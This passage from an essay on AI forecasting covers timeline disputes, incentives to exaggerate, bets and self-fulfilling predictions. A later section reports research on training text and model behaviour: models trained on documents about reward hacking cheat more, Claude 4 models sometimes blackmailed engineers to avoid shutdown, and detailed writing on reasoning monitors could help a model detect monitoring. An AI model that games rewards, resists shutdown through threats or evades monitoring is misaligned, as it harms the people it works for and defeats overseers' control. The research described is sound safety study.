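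Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that many measures would be suitable, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, because general improvements show up in all of them. Wu's objection still has some force, because METR's staff found little use for the tests that models designed.

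In a discussion published on 27 November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their main disagreement is about whether AI can keep finding better algorithms with roughly the same chips and data, so that each improvement speeds up the next many times over. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect that.

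The two men agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge and that the world needs a plan either way. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Under the cost-loss rule, a 20% chance of losing control of AI would justify a very expensive precaution, so their disagreement about a pause can't be only about dates. They also disagreed about how well powerful AIs would treat people, and someone who expects AIs to be kind will find an intelligence explosion less frightening.

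Their forecasts could lead to different choices in the earlier example. Erdil would choose the four-year project, since his median of 2040 leaves plenty of time to finish it. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. The four-year project would be worth more to him only if he also thought there was at least about a 20% chance that full automation would not happen by the end of 2030.

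Other sceptics doubt that faster research will lead to an intelligence explosion at all. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises several of their arguments. In September Ramez Naam argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, that each advance would take much more money and computing power than the last, and that progress hadn't sped up. METR's estimate has since weakened his third point, at least for Anthropic. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of it costs more than before, and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Cotra's calculation includes the same effect, but she disagrees with them about whether the amount of research AI can do will grow fast enough to make up for it.

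Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, predicts in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that within a few years models will be better than any human at the engineering behind large training runs. That would make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models dramatically different in nature. A researcher could accept every recent result about coding and still hold this view.

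### Counting the same evidence twice

The alarming forecasts that half a dozen well-known people had made by late November were not half a dozen independent reasons to worry. METR's report had influenced the AI Futures Project, Cotra, Christiano and Patel, and several of them had also helped one another. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who worked on AI 2027, for help with his essay. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes expecting an even earlier date after hearing Christiano's interview.

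Whether experts formed their views independently can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose you give a milestone a 20% chance of coming soon, or odds of 1 to 4. Three experts then say they expect it soon, and you judge that each is twice as likely to say so if it is coming soon as if it isn't. If they worked separately, your odds double three times, to 8 to 4, or 67%. If all three are repeating one report, your odds double only once, to 2 to 4, or 33%.

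Deferring to people who know more is often sensible, provided forecasters say when they do it, as Kokotajlo did. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested to him that the gain from AI coding was doubling every 3.6 months, but in August he used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. With 3.6 months, the same calculation gives November 2027 instead of May 2028. Averaging Kokotajlo's date with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

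A forecaster can help by publishing two probabilities, one from before they consulted anyone and one from after. Readers learn much more from "I gave this 25% from my own reading, and 40% after talking to Lifland" than from 40% alone.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

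Even the public evidence depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz notes that, from released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and the pace otherwise didn't change. Including Anthropic's internal models makes that much harder to argue and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR was free to say where redactions affected its findings, which makes its report more trustworthy than an ordinary company statement. Still, researchers who rely on it are trusting METR's judgment, and they should tell their readers so. They can do this with a conditional prediction, such as "35% if METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, and 15% if it isn't." If Anthropic later releases the missing evidence, readers will know how the forecast should change.

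### What a near date does to people

A forecast with accurate probabilities can still lead people to make bad decisions about their own lives. They may drop work that would take five years, or work so hard that they are too exhausted to continue if the predicted date passes uneventfully. In mid-2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong asked people worried about AI to consider chilling out in 2028 if the world still looked much the same. The writer suspected that some talk of doom came from emotional distress rather than a calibrated view of the evidence, and that repeated alarms were exhausting people and wasting their talent.

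Several people replied that 2028 was the wrong year. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence against their views. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030. The writer hadn't known that so many people expected later dates. Others conceded that forecasts of an early date spread more easily, and one argued that such forecasts deserve extra attention anyway, because only an early arrival requires people to act now.

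Another reply was that we learn very little about the danger from a delay. If superintelligence comes in 2035 instead of 2027, and nobody has learned to control it by then, it will be just as dangerous. This is a good answer to anyone who would stop worrying in 2028, but it doesn't help someone who is already worn out.

The replies disagreed about how hard to work. One person said they would work about as hard if their timelines shortened by five years or lengthened by 15, because they were building things that would be useful either way. Another claimed that people can work far more than 40 hours a week for about 12 weeks before they start getting less done, though someone else asked for evidence. A third thought that working as hard as possible now and relaxing in 2028 was exactly backwards, and that most people should take it easier and save their energy for when the end was near, unless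 they believed it was less than two years away.

In November 2026 the exception would apply to everyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's new forecast. If they work as hard as they can through 2027 and the milestone isn't reached, they will start 2028 exhausted, with the danger still ahead of them. A safer plan is to work intensely for a fixed period, such as the three months before an important vote or model release, and to book a holiday for the end of it before starting.

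## Resisting the incentives to exaggerate

A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely gets the best expected Brier score by publishing 70%. But most people who publish predictions about AI also want something else, such as readers, investors or new laws, and a more extreme number may help them get it.

### Ten forecasters and one prize

Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a 70% chance. A single prize goes to whoever scores best on that one question, with a random draw if there is a tie. This is how one of them would do by publishing different numbers while the other nine say 70%:

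| Published probability | Chance of winning the prize | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 10% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |
| 0% | 30% | 0.70 |

The person who says 100% wins whenever the event happens. Even the person who says 0% wins three times as often as an honest forecaster, though all ten forecasters think 0% is badly wrong. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes the general problem that, when only the winner gets anything, forecasters can gain by making their scores more variable, even if that makes their scores worse on average.

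The other nine have the same incentive. If seven people say 100% and three say 0%, each again has a one-in-ten chance of winning (0.7/7 or 0.3/3), and nobody can do better by switching. Readers would then think the ten disagree sharply, even though they all believe the probability is 70%. The average of their answers would still be 70%, so it would be a better guide than any single answer.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that forecasters who care about beating a rival, as well as about their own score, should usually move their probabilities towards 0 or 100%. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that contests push forecasts too far apart, but that concern for reputation can push them together. If people assume that forecasters are honest, a forecaster who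 wants to look well informed will stay close to what everyone already expects. So if an academic and a blogger both privately give AGI by 2028 a 40% chance, the academic might publish 15% to protect their reputation, and the blogger might publish 80% to beat rivals.

### Bold calls and famous experts

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that getting an extreme prediction right can be a sign of poor judgment. It draws on a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. A summary of the research, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), reports that the economists closest to the conventional view were the most accurate overall. It also reports that people admired economists whose contrarian predictions had come true once or twice, although most of those economists' forecasts were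 wrong.

Suppose 100 economists make forecasts every year, and a crash happens one year in 20. Ten of them predict a crash every year. The other 90 are careful, and each has a 10% chance of predicting a given crash. After a crash, about 19 economists can say they predicted it, but ten of them had also predicted one in every quiet year.

The evidence from real forecasts is limited. A writer on the markets blog Daily Speculations objected that it covers only mid-2002 to mid-2005. The argument also depends on extreme outcomes being rare, but AI has beaten most forecasters' expectations on benchmarks several times since 2022. Someone who was right about many separate benchmarks deserves more credit than someone who was right about one crash.

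Tetlock studied political and economic experts for almost 20 years, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues. A likely reason, according to Marquette University Law School, is that reporters and television bookers look for experts who make strong, coherent points. Experts who explain everything with one big idea suit them well. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The guessing game* that such people have made more than their share of brilliant predictions but are less accurate on average.

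Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so they couldn't have gained publicity by exaggerating to him. The famous ones probably believed their overconfident forecasts. The media can therefore fill their coverage with exaggerated predictions just by choosing the boldest forecasters, even if every forecaster is sincere.

### Who gains from which forecast about AI

A company that is raising money gains if investors think its product will soon do most people's work, but company leaders' forecasts still differ. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Elon Musk as expecting AGI by the end of 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as giving it about a 50% chance by 2030. In February 2026, Metaculus users put the 50% point at 2033, so Hassabis's date is roughly midway between Musk's and theirs. We therefore can't work out how far to adjust a forecast from the forecaster's financial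 interest alone.

Critics have interests too, because someone known for doubting AI loses standing by admitting that it has improved. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus said AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree, but by the autumn many did. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published in November, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to a computer's victory over the world chess champion in 1997, which he says didn't lead to much else. He argued that Alpöge had guided the AI for months and that the method relied on tools that exist only for mathematics. We would expect a sceptic to say this, but it could still be true, and someone could test it by giving AI a comparable problem without an expert to guide it.

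Campaigners need people to feel that a problem is urgent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) responded with a mock tournament of ways for the world to end. Coxon's resignation suggests that he was sincere, but not that he was right. His "could" might mean 1% or 50%. We would learn much more about what AI companies' staff believe from an anonymous survey.

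### Checking the claim as well as the motive

Two announcements about mathematics show that knowing someone has a stake in a claim isn't enough to tell whether it's true. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his list meant only that he hadn't seen a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers.

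In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anthropic stood to gain at least as much from this as OpenAI had from the earlier claim, but this one was true. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so readers didn't have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic.

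Nobody can check a prediction that thoroughly before its deadline, but someone with a stake in the outcome can still be the better forecaster. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician whom Ren and Khoja chose as a judge, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) identifies Besiroglu as a co-founder of Mechanize, which makes environments for training AI, so he had a financial interest in AI progress.

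*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms of a bet between Besiroglu and Litt. For Besiroglu to win, AI would have to write number theory papers by March 2030 that are as good as those the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, published in 2025. It would have to work without detailed guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt himself would be the judge. He put up $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so the bet made sense for him only if he gave AI less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

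Litt conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months later. No AI had yet met the terms, but he told Be Giant in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he expected one to do so very soon. He had thought models would need more of a human mathematician's skills, but their vast knowledge made up for many of those they lacked. Anyone who had dismissed Besiroglu's forecast because of his business would have dismissed the better one.

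### Scores, disclosure and complete lists

Scoring forecasters on many questions makes large exaggerations less attractive, even when there is only one prize. Suppose the ten forecasters answer several unrelated questions, and all ten believe 70% on each, but one says 100% every time. With ten questions, the exaggerator still wins about 15% of the time, compared with 10% if they answered honestly. With 20 questions, the chance falls to about 4%. Adding questions does much less to discourage small exaggerations. Someone who says 71% every time would win almost half the time even with 100 questions, but an extra percentage point does readers little harm.

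A contest can also entirely remove the incentive to exaggerate. Vaughan, Pennock, Krause and colleagues (2021) designed single-prize contests in which honest forecasts give the best chance of winning. One way is to award the prize by lottery, with better scores earning better odds. Suppose each of the ten forecasters starts with a 10% chance of winning, which then rises or falls by a tenth of the gap between their Brier score and the others' average. Exaggerating to 100% makes the expected score worse by 0.09, so it lowers the chance of winning to 9.1%. Newspapers don't choose whom to interview by lottery, however, so a forecaster outside a contest has to rely on a long record.

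Forecasters who disclose an interest show readers which way a forecast might be wrong, though not by how much. A useful disclosure is specific, such as "I own shares in Nvidia, which would probably rise if people believed this forecast." Non-financial interests matter too, so a campaigner might write, "I have spent three years arguing for a pause, and a later date would make one harder to argue for."

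Readers also need to know what a forecaster has left out. When OpenAI published AI solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If it had tried 500 problems in total, the average cost per solution could have been close to $100,000.

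Forecasters can also exaggerate their accuracy by reminding readers only of their successes. Someone who makes 20 predictions at 50% and later mentions only the ten that came true will seem to have a perfect record. Publishing the complete list in advance prevents this. *Hurtling through 2026*, which checks predictions partway through the year, includes the ones that AI hasn't met. It also questions one apparent success, because people had probably done more work on the AI-made games than the prediction allowed.

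### What a bet can show

A bet makes exaggeration expensive. Someone who publishes 95% but believes 70% should expect to lose $25 on average if they risk $95 to win $5.

The best-known bet between an AI sceptic and an optimist dates from 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to writing Oscar-calibre screenplays. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide.

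At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he gives AI more than about a 91% chance (20/22). It makes sense for Marcus at any probability below that, so he could have thought AI would probably succeed and still accepted. The published terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides who chooses the charity, and even the 91% is only a rough guide to what Brundage believed.

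The bet is still open in December 2026. Marcus last published a count in his predictions for 2026, where he said that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none. Even if AI can do all six of the easier tasks by the deadline, Brundage will need two of the four hardest. One of these is converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check, which looks much more achievable after the Riemann proof. If AI does that, he would still need it to write a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, with little or no human help. If he offers the Riemann proof as the discovery, the judges will have to decide how much Alpöge's guidance counts against it.

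Bettors can avoid some of this guesswork by publishing their own probabilities alongside the stakes. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. The odds imply a probability of about 17%, but Remmelt put the chance at about 25% and Marcus at about 4%.

A refusal to bet is harder to interpret. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet Musk $500,000 against his forecast of AGI. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor then offered to raise another proposed bet to $10 million. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted either offer. He may have doubted his own forecasts, or he may have minded losing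 in public more than losing the money, since $500,000 means little to a billionaire.

Bets on catastrophe work badly because the pessimist can't collect if everyone is dead. The optimist can pay first to avoid this. For example, the optimist could pay $1,000 now, and the pessimist would pay back $2,000 in ten years if humanity survives. But this is also a loan at about 7% a year, so someone with no fear of AI might accept it to pay off a credit card. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to save up $2,000 despite expecting to be dead before it is due.

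Bets on the distant future also tie up money. Someone who stakes $1,000 at even odds and is 90% sure of winning expects to end up with $1,800. The same $1,000 saved at 5% interest would grow to that amount in about 12 years, so even a very confident forecaster has a good reason to refuse a bet about 2060. Advanced AI might also change what money is worth by then.

People who disagree about catastrophe can bet on an earlier event instead. For example, the two people who put the chance of a cyberattack on a power grid at 1% and 80% could bet on it at even odds, and each would expect to make money.

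## Allowing for predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a forecaster publishes an 80% chance of a successful cyberattack on a power grid, and the grid's operators are alarmed enough to repair their systems. An attack then fails, and the forecast looks wrong because the operators acted on it. A prediction can also make an event more likely, in which case the forecaster gets credit for predicting something the prediction helped cause.

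### Bank runs and wheat prices

The sociologist Robert Merton made the second effect famous. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at first and comes true because people act on it. The prophet can then cite the bank's failure as proof that the prophecy was true from the start.

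One way to expose a self-fulfilling prophecy is to look at cases where people have dropped the belief behind it. Merton's example is white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming these workers were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of them with few jobs besides strikebreaking. In industries where unions had admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared.

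Merton mentions the opposite effect, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives a standard example in which an economist forecasts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in price. Farmers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself depends partly on whether people want to do what others are doing. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" if they do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits and tend to defeat a forecast of heavy traffic, while depositors in a bank run are trackers and tend to fulfil a forecast of collapse.

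### Whether a published number can still be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions to an authoritative economic forecast would always invalidate it (as recounted in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). But *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react can publish the number that will be right after they have reacted.

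Suppose an event has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. Announcing a probability p makes people take precautions, which change the true probability to

r(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p.

Announcing 60% lowers the true probability to 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 36%, so the forecast is far too high. Announcing 36% causes less alarm, and the true probability is then about 46%, so that forecast is too low. The only forecast that still matches the true probability after it is announced is the solution to p = 0.6 − 0.4p, which is p = 0.6/1.4, or about 43%.

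The general argument can be shown on a square graph, with the published probability along the bottom and the resulting true probability up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. If the line has a break, there may be no such point. For example, if a government acts only on forecasts of 50% or more, and its action cuts the chance from 60% to 20%, then every forecast below 50% is too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high. A single decision-maker who follows the cost-loss rule can cause a jump like this, but many decision-makers with different thresholds would smooth it out.

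Finding the right number is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster has to know how much people will believe the forecast. If they react half as strongly in the first example, r(p) becomes 0.6 − 0.2p, and the correct number is 50% instead of 43%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

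Computer scientists now study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", from a 2020 paper of that title by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. A navigation app, for example, may send so many drivers down a quiet road that it fills up. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is still the best fit to the data that result from its use. In the earlier example, 43% is a stable point. A forecaster could find it by publishing a number, seeing how people react and revising, which would give forecasts of 60%, 36%, 46%, 42% and then 43%. This works because each change in the forecast moves the true probability by only 0.4 times as much.

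A stable forecast isn't always a good one to publish. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic, and any published forecast of 50% or more makes them panic. Both 10% and 99% would be correct if published. But the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would publish 99% and start the bank run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning.

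Most forecasters have too few readers to worry about their predictions changing the outcome. If the true probability were 0.6 − 0.01p, where p is the announced probability, announcing 60% would lower it only to 59.4%.

### The year-2000 bug

In the late 1990s many people warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so a program might treat 2000 as 1900. Down To Earth puts the total cost of preparing at around $300 billion. The date passed with only minor problems, and many people decided the danger had been exaggerated, perhaps to make money for programmers.

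The quiet New Year of 2000 was poor evidence of whether repairs had prevented a Y2K disaster or the bug had never been serious, because little would have gone wrong in either case. The best evidence comes from computers that nobody had repaired.

The economist Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted, although the work prevented some fairly minor problems. He thinks the evidence available by early 1999 justified a cheaper policy of "fix on failure", or repairing systems after they went wrong. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* notes that Russia, China and some small African countries spent little and had few problems.

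The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* objects that software patches went out worldwide, so countries that did little benefited from other people's work. It adds that code reviews and preparedness exercises had shown the bug would have done much more damage if left alone. This weakens the comparison between countries, but a supplier's patch wouldn't repair a program that a Russian bank had written for itself, so the lack of trouble in Russia is still some evidence for Quiggin's view.

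The bug was real, and people mainly disagree about how many of the repairs could have waited. Waiting until a system fails to fix it is sensible if the failure only delays an invoice, but not if it switches off a hospital's emergency equipment. Someone who warns about AI should therefore say whether people could repair the damage afterwards.

### Investment and rivalry

In another of Merton's examples, two countries believe war is inevitable. Each responds to the other's moves with "defensive" ones of its own, their stocks of weapons grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Forecasts of imminent superintelligence might work the same way. If American and Chinese officials read that the first country to build it will dominate the world, both have a reason to hurry.

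A published forecast could also change what companies do. Suppose two companies would each skip a six-month safety test if they thought the other would probably launch within a year. A forecast that gave each a 60% chance of launching within a year would make both skip the test and launch sooner than planned.

During the Cold War, in the late 1950s, American politicians and officials warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The warnings added to the pressure to build American missiles faster. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

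It is harder to show that this is happening with AI. JD Vance, for instance, has read AI 2027, but he might have worried about falling behind China anyway. Investment in AI has grown while predictions have become more dramatic, but company leaders have a reason to make bold predictions when they need money. The two would therefore rise together even if the predictions had no effect. The companies' fast-growing revenue also gives investors a reason to spend, even without forecasts.

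Forecasts can also encourage people to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, for example, used its own forecasts to call for a pause. A government budget request or investor's memo that cited a forecast as a reason to spend more would be better evidence that forecasts speed up development. For now, that claim is plausible, but nobody can responsibly estimate the size of the effect.

A forecaster can avoid making a race look more attractive than it is. "China will have superintelligence by 2029" gives American readers a reason to try to get there first. "Whichever country builds superintelligence by 2029 will probably not be able to control it" gives the same date but much less reason to hurry.

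### Courses and job offers

Students who react to a forecast of job losses can make one version of it false and another true. Suppose 1,000 people a year train as accountants and 1,000 jobs are open to them. A forecaster correctly predicts that AI will cut the openings to 700, and 400 students respond by choosing another course. That leaves 600 new accountants for 700 jobs, so a prediction that new accountants would struggle to find work is now false because students acted on it, as happened with the wheat forecast. But firms can hire only 600 new accountants, 40% fewer than before, so a prediction that this hiring would fall by at least 35% comes true, although AI alone would have cut it by only 30%.

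In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later. If medical students had all taken the advice, patients would now be waiting much longer for someone to read their scans.

Employers' reactions are more likely to make the forecast come true. A manager who expects AI to do junior work next year may stop hiring juniors now, so those jobs disappear before AI can do them. Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs could have this effect if enough managers believed it. One sign would be firms cutting hiring for tasks their AI systems still fail at. The Northline example has separate predictions about calls and jobs, which would reveal this.

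National employment figures don't yet show a large effect from AI, so any effect from predictions about AI has probably been small too, or limited to a few occupations. Menon and Zhang's experiment with automation dates measured opinions, not which course people would take or whom they would hire, so we can't conclude from it whether predictions change those decisions. Someone choosing a degree has far more at stake than someone answering a survey. A university could test the effect on students by sending a forecast to a random half of its applicants and comparing the courses the two halves choose.

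### Training models on predictions of misbehaviour

Of the ways predictions about AI might change the outcome, the one with the most experimental evidence is their effect on the models trained on them. AI models learn from text on the internet, some of which predicts that AI will deceive people or seize power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that models may learn from such text that powerful AI tends to misbehave, and then misbehave too. It suggests filtering the text out, though this might make models less capable.

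In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating on the task. The documents discussed cheating but didn't demonstrate it. In the most capable model, the rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents that described Claude as never cheating lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed most of the worst effects and left the others much weaker.

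Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further by training small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, including one based on a passage from AI 2027 in which an AI designs its successor to be loyal to it. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training.

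| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus about 1% documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Internet text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus about 1% documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to other scenarios. After post-training, that model made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Removing text about AI made a larger difference, but the filter also removed science fiction about evil computers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of predictions. Good examples had by far the largest effect, and much of it remained after post-training. The models were far less capable than leading ones, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one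 training run for each mixture.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger model, similar to o4-mini. The effect appeared on questions close to the training documents, but tended to fade after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic chatbot and agent tests, the model trained on bad examples did not differ consistently from the one trained on good examples.

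Anthropic's later work gives more support to the worry. In one test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on what their original training text had taught them to expect of an AI, most likely through science fiction. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as calling internet text about evil AI the "original source" of the behaviour. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because such training might reduce blackmail whatever caused it.

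Descriptions of people may also affect how a model behaves. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained a model on documents that portrayed most AI users as exploiting others. In a game where the model could send up to $10 to a partner, it sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Training on text about misaligned AI didn't reproduce these effects.

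*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on a forum about doing good effectively, responded to Hu and colleagues' result by warning that published descriptions of AI threats may make those threats more likely. The risk from a single forecast is tiny. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of bad examples, equivalent to more than a million 3,000-word articles. Keeping a forecast private would also deprive people of the warning. But Tice and colleagues point out that detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model detect when it is being monitored. Forecasters can usually leave out such details without weakening the prediction.

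### Publishing the condition and the action

If a forecast might change what people do, the forecaster can publish two conditional predictions, one with a particular action and one without it. A forecast about the power grid might read:

> If the national grid's operators do not pass an independent security test by 31 December 2027, there is a 12% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the grid between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2030. Passing the test by the deadline would lower the chance to 4%. I think there is a 50% chance that they will pass in time.

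Together these give an overall probability of 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%. If the forecast leads the operators to take the test seriously, the overall probability will move towards 4%, but the two conditional probabilities can stay the same. Other reactions could still change them. For example, an attacker might read that the grid hasn't passed and target it.

Saying that passing a test "would lower" the risk is a claim about the test's effect, whereas "if they pass, the chance is 4%" could just describe the kind of operator that passes. Operators may take a test because they have already seen several attempted attacks, so grids that pass could face more danger than grids that never tried, even if the test makes every one of them safer. A forecaster who recommends an action should say how much difference the action itself would make.

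On 1 January 2028 the forecaster should record what happened, with a source:

> The operators passed the test in October 2027, according to the energy regulator. The 4% prediction now applies, and the 12% prediction is void.

The forecaster should also define a pass in the original prediction, or people will argue about whether a grid with half of its faults repaired has passed. If the regulator cites the forecast as a reason for ordering the test, the forecaster should record that, because it is some of the best evidence that the forecast had an effect.

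Without this record, if 2030 passed without an attack, people would argue about why, as they did after the year-2000 bug. The record can't prove that the test prevented an attack, but readers can use it to see which number to judge. Comparing many grids that passed the test with similar ones that didn't would provide better evidence, as unrepaired computers did in 2000.

The AI Futures Project says its 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. It could add a second probability for the case in which companies do slow down, and specify how much they would have to cut their research, and for how many months, for it to count as a slowdown.

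## Scoring, correcting and answering for misses

Once the deadlines have passed, a forecaster can score all the predictions with the Brier formula. Suppose someone published ten predictions for 2026, five at 70% and five at 20%. Three of the 70% predictions came true, and so did two of the 20% predictions.

| Stated probability | Outcome | Predictions | Squared error for each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
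| 70% | Happened | 3 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 70% | Did not happen | 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 20% | Happened | 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 20% | Did not happen | 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The errors add up to 2.65, so the Brier score for the ten predictions is 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The forecaster looks overconfident, because events given a 70% chance happened 60% of the time and events given a 20% chance happened 40% of the time.

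Bad luck could easily explain this result. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 47% chance of seeing three or fewer of the five 70% predictions come true, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more of the 20% predictions come true. If the events are independent, both happen about one time in eight. The same forecaster would score worse than 0.25 about one time in six.

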